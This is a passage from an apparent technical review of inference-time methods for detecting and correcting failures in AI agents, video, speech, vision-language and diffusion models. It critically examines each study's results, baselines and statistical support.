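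| Where a perfect detector fires | 100% | 0% | 2.00% |

Random selection treats as many outputs as the detector does, so the gap between 5.24% and 3.08% comes from which outputs are treated. Even a perfect detector leaves a 2% failure rate, because the intervention can't fix those failures.

Under the break-even rule given earlier, the intervention lowers the failure rate if failures make up more than $d/(r+d)$ of the outputs it treats. That threshold is 7.7% here. Failures make up 30% of the outputs the detector flags (400 of 1,350), so a much worse detector would still help.

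This assumes that the fix and break rates are the same for flagged outputs as for all outputs, which is doubtful. Flagged successes may be borderline and easy to break. If the system broke 30% of those 950 successes, or 285, the failure rate would be 5.45%, which is worse than doing nothing. The overall break rate could still be 5%, so a tester has to measure both rates on the flagged outputs.

### An accurate detector can still do harm

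In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict whether an agent's run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it rated a randomly chosen failing case riskier than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. When the predicted risk passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning.

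On 100 questions that require combining facts from several documents, undoing actions left GLM-4.7's success rate unchanged at 70.3%, lowered Qwen-3-8B's from 57.0% to 53.3%, and cut MiniMax-M2.1's from 64.0% to 38.0%. Nearly all the harm came from undoing actions in the first two steps, on questions that the agent would otherwise have answered straight away. After one action was undone, the agent often dropped a correct answer and started searching needlessly.

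For Qwen-3-8B, Vasudev and colleagues also intervened at random steps, as often as the detector would have. Success was 49.0% with random timing and 51.0% with the detector, a difference well within the noise for 100 questions. The detector's accuracy at predicting failures therefore gave almost no practical advantage, because the intervention itself caused most of the harm.

With perfect detection, so that the intervention was applied only to runs that would have failed, Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose to an estimated 64.7%, which means the intervention fixed about 18% of failures. As a control, making two ordinary attempts and always choosing the better one gave a success rate of 68.0%, so the second attempt fixed about 26% of failures. The intervention also did worse than a second attempt for the other two agents. However, a second attempt requires another full run and some way to recognise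 the better result.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention, to estimate how often it fixes failures and how often it breaks successes before deployment. In simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time in the pilot. The intervention fixed about 12% of failures and broke about 56% of successes. At those rates it should help if the model fails more than 82% of the time without it, as Qwen-3-8B did. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version raised success from 5.8% to 8.6% (p = 0.014).

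This support is weaker than it looks. At that failure rate, one pass through 50 tasks gives only about five successes for estimating the break rate. The 8.6% is also the best result of four versions, and a simple correction for that would raise the p-value to about 0.06.

### Stopping a bad video early

The video system of Kwon and colleagues scores a rough preview early in sampling. It flagged 872 of 1,800 samples for CogVideoX-5B and 811 for Wan2.1-1.3B. Since that is nearly half the videos, the system comes closer to targeting the weaker half than to targeting rare failures.

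The detector finds weaker videos. On the 946 prompts of VBench, a standard video benchmark, it flagged 384 for CogVideoX-5B. A separate model scored how well each video matched its prompt, from 1 to 5. Without the intervention, flagged videos averaged 3.55, and the published averages imply about 4.00 for the rest. With the intervention, the flagged group averaged 3.91.

Running the flagged videos to completion shows how they would have turned out without the intervention, but not whether the intervention helped more than a new random seed would have. All the corrections abandon the unfinished video and start again almost from the beginning, so a video that began badly by chance might have improved anyway. Testing this would require a control, missing here, that reruns only the flagged prompts with a new seed and the same wording.

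The nearest comparison in the study draws three videos for every prompt and keeps the one that best matches the text. These are the VBench scores for CogVideoX-5B:

| Method | Overall | Requested content | Visual quality | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One video, no intervention | 0.778 | 0.680 | 0.803 | 0% |
| Best of three | 0.787 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 200% |
| Finish, rewrite the prompt, regenerate | 0.793 | 0.716 | 0.813 | 44% |
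| Early detection and correction | 0.800 | 0.735 | 0.816 | 17% |

Fresh draws achieved 0.048 of the 0.055 gain in requested content, so most of that gain may not depend on diagnosing the failure. They did not improve visual quality, so the intervention is a likelier cause of the gain there. For Wan2.1-1.3B, fresh draws achieved about half of the gain in requested content. The comparison is inexact because best-of-three redraws every prompt and chooses among finished videos, while the early system commits to its corrected version.

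The time saving is clearer, since stopping a bad video early takes much less time than finishing it and starting again. But for Wan2.1-1.3B, the share of videos with substantial movement fell from 54% to 40%, a side effect that would matter to many users. Rewriting every prompt, without the early detector, reduced the share to 32%, so the rewriting probably caused the drop. The share did not change for CogVideoX-5B.

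For CogVideoX-5B, raising the detector's threshold from 0.22 to 0.30 increased the extra time from 17% to 39% but the overall score only from 0.800 to 0.806. The score for requested content fell from 0.735 to 0.725. Kwon and colleagues report averages and distributions of scores, which don't show how many acceptable videos the system made worse.

### Rolling speech back to the point of failure

A speech model can fail partway through a recording that was fine until then. In *Taming Long-Form Text-to-Speech*, Wang, Durmuş and colleagues (2026) repair such recordings without starting over. They define a skip as at least 10 consecutive missing words, and a hallucination as a run of at least 20 wrong or added words.

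Some of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text it draws on, follow its place in the script as it speaks. The method, LACI, uses them as follows:

1. Divide the script into equal sections and count how many generation steps the model spends on each.
2. Flag a skip if the model moves past a section after far fewer steps than usual, and a hallucination if it stays in one place far too long.
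3. Go back to where the problem began and continue with a new random seed.
4. Force the model to read in order until it has passed the point where the detector fired, then remove the restriction.

An older method, ACI, applies the same restriction throughout. Wang and colleagues compared the two on 144 scripts from customer-service calls, with ten seeds for each. The table gives the average and worst word error rates over the ten seeds for the small model Qwen3-TTS-0.6B.

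| Words in script | No intervention | Always on (ACI) | After detection (LACI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 2.7% / 5.4% | 2.7% / 6.0% | 2.7% / 5.4% |
| 500–1,000 | 3.5% / 6.5% | 3.4% / 9.3% | 2.9% / 3.9% |
| 1,000–1,500 | 4.2% / 11.2% | 2.8% / 6.0% | 2.5% / 3.3% |
| 1,500 or more | 16.6% / 35.2% | 3.7% / 11.5% | 2.9% / 3.4% |

For scripts of 500 to 1,000 words, the always-on restriction slightly reduced the average error but made the worst recording much worse. LACI improved both. A separate speech recogniser measured the errors, so the evaluation did not rely on the detector itself.

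The comparison supports intervening selectively, but it doesn't show which part of the repair matters. LACI goes back, changes the seed, restricts the reading order and retries if necessary. A version with the same detector and number of retries but no restriction on reading order would show how much the new seed achieves on its own.

With another model, VoxCPM2, selective intervention did worse than always-on intervention on the longest scripts. Without intervention, 70% of these recordings contained a skip or hallucination. LACI reduced this to 57%, and the always-on version reduced it to 34%. This is consistent with the high failure rate, because when most recordings fail, an always-on intervention has few good ones to damage. Neither method repaired the worst recordings, whose word error rate stayed above 30%.

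The worst failures can also occur within a single recording. A few seconds in the wrong voice would have little effect on a similarity score for the whole recording. When the task was to imitate a speaker, Wang and colleagues measured voice similarity in every eight-second window and took the lowest value across windows and seeds. With two minutes of reference audio, LACI raised this minimum from 0.01 to 0.47.

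### Intervening less often or at better moments

*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tests whether intervening less often reduces any harm that intervention does. In the method it examines, a small instruction-tuned model guides a larger model that has not been instruction-tuned. Whenever the larger model gives its top token a probability below 0.4, the small model chooses the token instead.

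Pairs of models with more frequent intervention tended to get worse results. The correlation was significant on three of six benchmarks, and results were generally poor when the small model chose more than about 20% of the tokens. This correlation doesn't show that the interventions caused the poor results, since a badly matched pair or a hard question could cause both. Gan and colleagues therefore capped intervention at 15% of tokens. The cap discarded good suggestions along with bad ones, and accuracy on school maths problems fell for all four pairs they tested, in one case from 54% to 46%.

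Their alternative, BlendIn, mixes the two models' probabilities at uncertain tokens. If $b$ and $g$ are the top probabilities of the larger and the guiding model, the guiding model's weight is

$$\frac{g}{b+g} + 0.1 \times q$$

where $q$ is the probability that the larger model gives to the guiding model's favourite token. If $b = 0.3$, $g = 0.6$ and $q = 0.2$, the weight is about 0.69. This limits suggestions that the guiding model is unsure of, but a confident mistake still gets a large weight.

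The benefit is unproven. On full test sets, BlendIn changed accuracy by between zero and two percentage points, less than the margins of error. The largest relative gain in the study, from 10% to 15%, came from 100 questions in a safety test. On the full test, that pair scored 90% with either method. (Such different levels suggest that the two tests scored answers differently.)

*HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests timing more directly, using models that describe pictures and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. A common remedy, contrastive decoding, takes the model's next-token scores and subtracts part of the scores it produces when given a distorted picture or prompt. This favours words that depend on what the picture shows. But the method usually acts on every token and can spoil correct descriptions.

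HALMES turns on contrastive decoding only when a small classifier finds a suspicious pattern in the model's attention over the preceding tokens. On text segments leading up to an object's name, the classifier caught 86% of hallucinations for one model and wrongly flagged 13% of normal segments. In use it was much less selective, and contrastive decoding was active for about 70% of tokens.

Hu and colleagues compared this with random activation and with a repeating cycle, both also at 70%. The results are averages over five versions of contrastive decoding:

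| When contrastive decoding acts | Mentioned objects that are absent | Descriptions with an absent object | Real objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.5% | 37.0% | 38.8% |
| Always | 13.1% | 36.4% | 40.7% |
| Random 70% | 14.6% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| Repeating cycle, 70% | 14.7% | 36.5% | 41.0% |
| HALMES, about 70% | 12.3% | 32.4% | 44.8% |

Intervening less often did not help by itself, which suggests that the timing produced the gain. But the test used only 100 pictures, and the gap between 36.9% and 32.4% is four or five descriptions per hundred. The five versions also described the same pictures, so their average is less precise than an average over 500 different pictures would be.

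In most settings, HALMES rescued about 60% of the descriptions that always-on decoding had made worse. Some of these might have recovered in any new run, since they were selected for having gone badly. HALMES also worsened some descriptions that always-on decoding had improved. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. With one version of contrastive decoding, the hallucination rate on a broader test rose from 43% to 48%.

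### An objective that gives bad outcomes more weight

The second approach needs no failure detector. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, steer a diffusion model towards a better CVaR, the average over a stated worst share. Best-of-Tails, which adjusts its caution to the highest proxy scores, has no such term for the worst outcomes. Liang and Yu use costs, so high values are bad, and their tail is the costliest 20% of outputs. The sampler should minimise

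$$(1-\lambda)\,E[c] + \lambda\,\text{CVaR}[c] + \alpha\,\text{KL}$$

where $c$ is the cost of a finished output and $\lambda$ runs from 0 (only the average matters) to 1 (only the tail matters). The last term penalises departure from the original model, measured by the KL divergence along the whole sampling path. A smaller $\alpha$ allows stronger steering.

CVaR describes a whole set of outputs, whereas a sampler has to judge one at a time. A threshold $\eta$ solves this problem. For a given $\eta$, each output gets an adjusted cost:

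$$(1-\lambda)\,c + \lambda\left(\eta + \frac{\max(c-\eta,\,0)}{0.2}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, all outputs below the threshold count the same, and each unit of cost above it counts five times. Averaging the adjusted cost and choosing the best $\eta$ gives exactly the combination of mean and CVaR in the objective.

The method then works as follows:

1. Draw outputs from the unmodified model and use their costs to estimate the objective at any threshold. To find the best one, compare two points a third and two thirds of the way along the range, discard the outer third next to the worse point, and repeat.
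2. Train a separate network on the unmodified model's runs to predict, from an unfinished output, how far its final cost is likely to exceed the threshold.
3. At each denoising step, draw several candidates for the next state and pick one at random, with odds proportional to $e^{-\text{predicted adjusted cost}/\alpha}$.
4. Continue from that candidate until the output is finished.

The search in the first step can go wrong if the objective has several local minima, so Liang and Yu add a small penalty for moving far from a reference value. The penalty in their synthetic test was far weaker than their general proof requires (0.02 instead of more than 6.25), but an exhaustive search found nearly the same threshold.

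At the last denoising step, the sampler knows the costs exactly. Suppose it has three candidates, with $\lambda = 1$, $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$:

| Cost | Adjusted cost | Chance of selection, average-cost version | Chance of selection, CVaR version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 56% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 28% | 47% |
| 1.4 | 3 | 17% | 6% |

The CVaR version picks the worst candidate less often, but it no longer picks the best one more often than the middling one. Its average cost here is slightly higher (0.60 versus 0.59). Liang and Yu say that the CVaR objective does not guarantee a better mean, and warn that many outputs may fall just below the threshold.

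### What CVaR guidance changed

The first experiment generated points in a plane from a distribution with many extreme outliers. The penalty for each point grew with the square of its distance from a target, up to a cap of 50. Each method produced 1,000 points with each of ten seeds.

| Method | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 20% | Above the unguided model's 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.373 | 8.379 | 19.37% |
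| Average-cost guidance | 0.706 | 1.343 | 1.95% |
| CVaR guidance | 0.587 | 1.017 | none observed |

Average-cost guidance, which does not target the tail, achieved about 96% of the total reduction in CVaR. This makes sense because, at $\alpha = 1$, ten extra units of cost already make an output about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others. The CVaR version reduced the remaining tail by another quarter. In a separate run of 50,000 points, about two still exceeded the unguided model's 80th percentile.

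The lower mean may partly reflect stronger steering. If both samplers met their objectives exactly, the average-cost version would have the best possible combination of mean cost and KL penalty, so the CVaR version could have a lower mean only by moving further from the original model. A fair test therefore compares the samplers across a range of settings, as Liang and Yu did for the synthetic data by varying $\alpha$. The CVaR version had fewer high-cost points at every setting, and a better trade-off between the tail and the points' plausibility under the original model.

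The image experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two scores, the negative of the compressed file size and an aesthetic score, with a single setting of $\alpha$ for each. Higher is better for both scores. The results for the prompt "cat" include a second sampler, SMC, which runs many images in parallel and repeatedly replaces the less promising ones with copies of the others.

| Score and sampler | Guidance | Mean | Worst 20% |
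|---|---|---|---|
| File size, candidate selection | None | −96.0 | −123.4 |
| | Average-cost | −73.0 | −89.7 |
| | CVaR | −67.1 | −78.4 |
| File size, SMC | Average-cost | −60.0 | −74.6 |
| | CVaR | −64.5 | −73.6 |
| Aesthetic, candidate selection | None | 5.885 | 5.460 |
| | Average-cost | 5.917 | 5.515 |
| | CVaR | 5.929 | 5.534 |

With SMC, CVaR guidance clearly worsened the mean, while the improvement in the tail was about as large as its standard error. Average-cost guidance with SMC also had a better tail than CVaR guidance with candidate selection, so changing the sampler improved the tail more than changing the objective did.

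CVaR guidance raised the aesthetic score of the worst 20% of outputs (the tail) by only 0.019 more than average-cost guidance did, compared with a gap of about 0.4 between the mean and the tail. For the prompt "dog", average-cost guidance raised the mean from 5.561 to 5.571 but lowered the tail from 5.106 to 5.098, while CVaR guidance raised the tail to 5.131. This pattern would justify a tail objective, but the tail's drop under average-cost guidance is within the noise.

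The worst 20% is also a broad definition of the tail. If 1% of images were badly distorted, they would make up only a twentieth of the tail, and the sampler could improve the tail's average by making slightly dull images less dull. Narrowing the tail to the worst 1% would target the distorted images, but each unit of cost above the threshold would then be multiplied by 100. Liang and Yu set the threshold for each image prompt from 256 outputs, and only two or three of those would fall in the worst 1%.

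The theoretical guarantees also offer little protection at these settings. They bound the difference between the sampler's output distribution and the intended one in terms of the errors in the threshold and the cost predictions. For the synthetic test, the bound multiplies the prediction error by more than $e^{250}$, so it is too loose to be useful at any realistic level of error.

CVaR guidance can only reduce failures that the cost function measures. Liang and Yu note that a smaller file may only mean smoother areas and less detail, and does not make a picture better or a set of pictures more varied. With the aesthetic score, an attractive picture of the wrong animal would not count as a bad outcome. The tail in these tests also consists of unlucky samples from a single prompt. If the model draws cats well and rabbits badly, improving the worst cat pictures does not help people who ask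 for rabbits.
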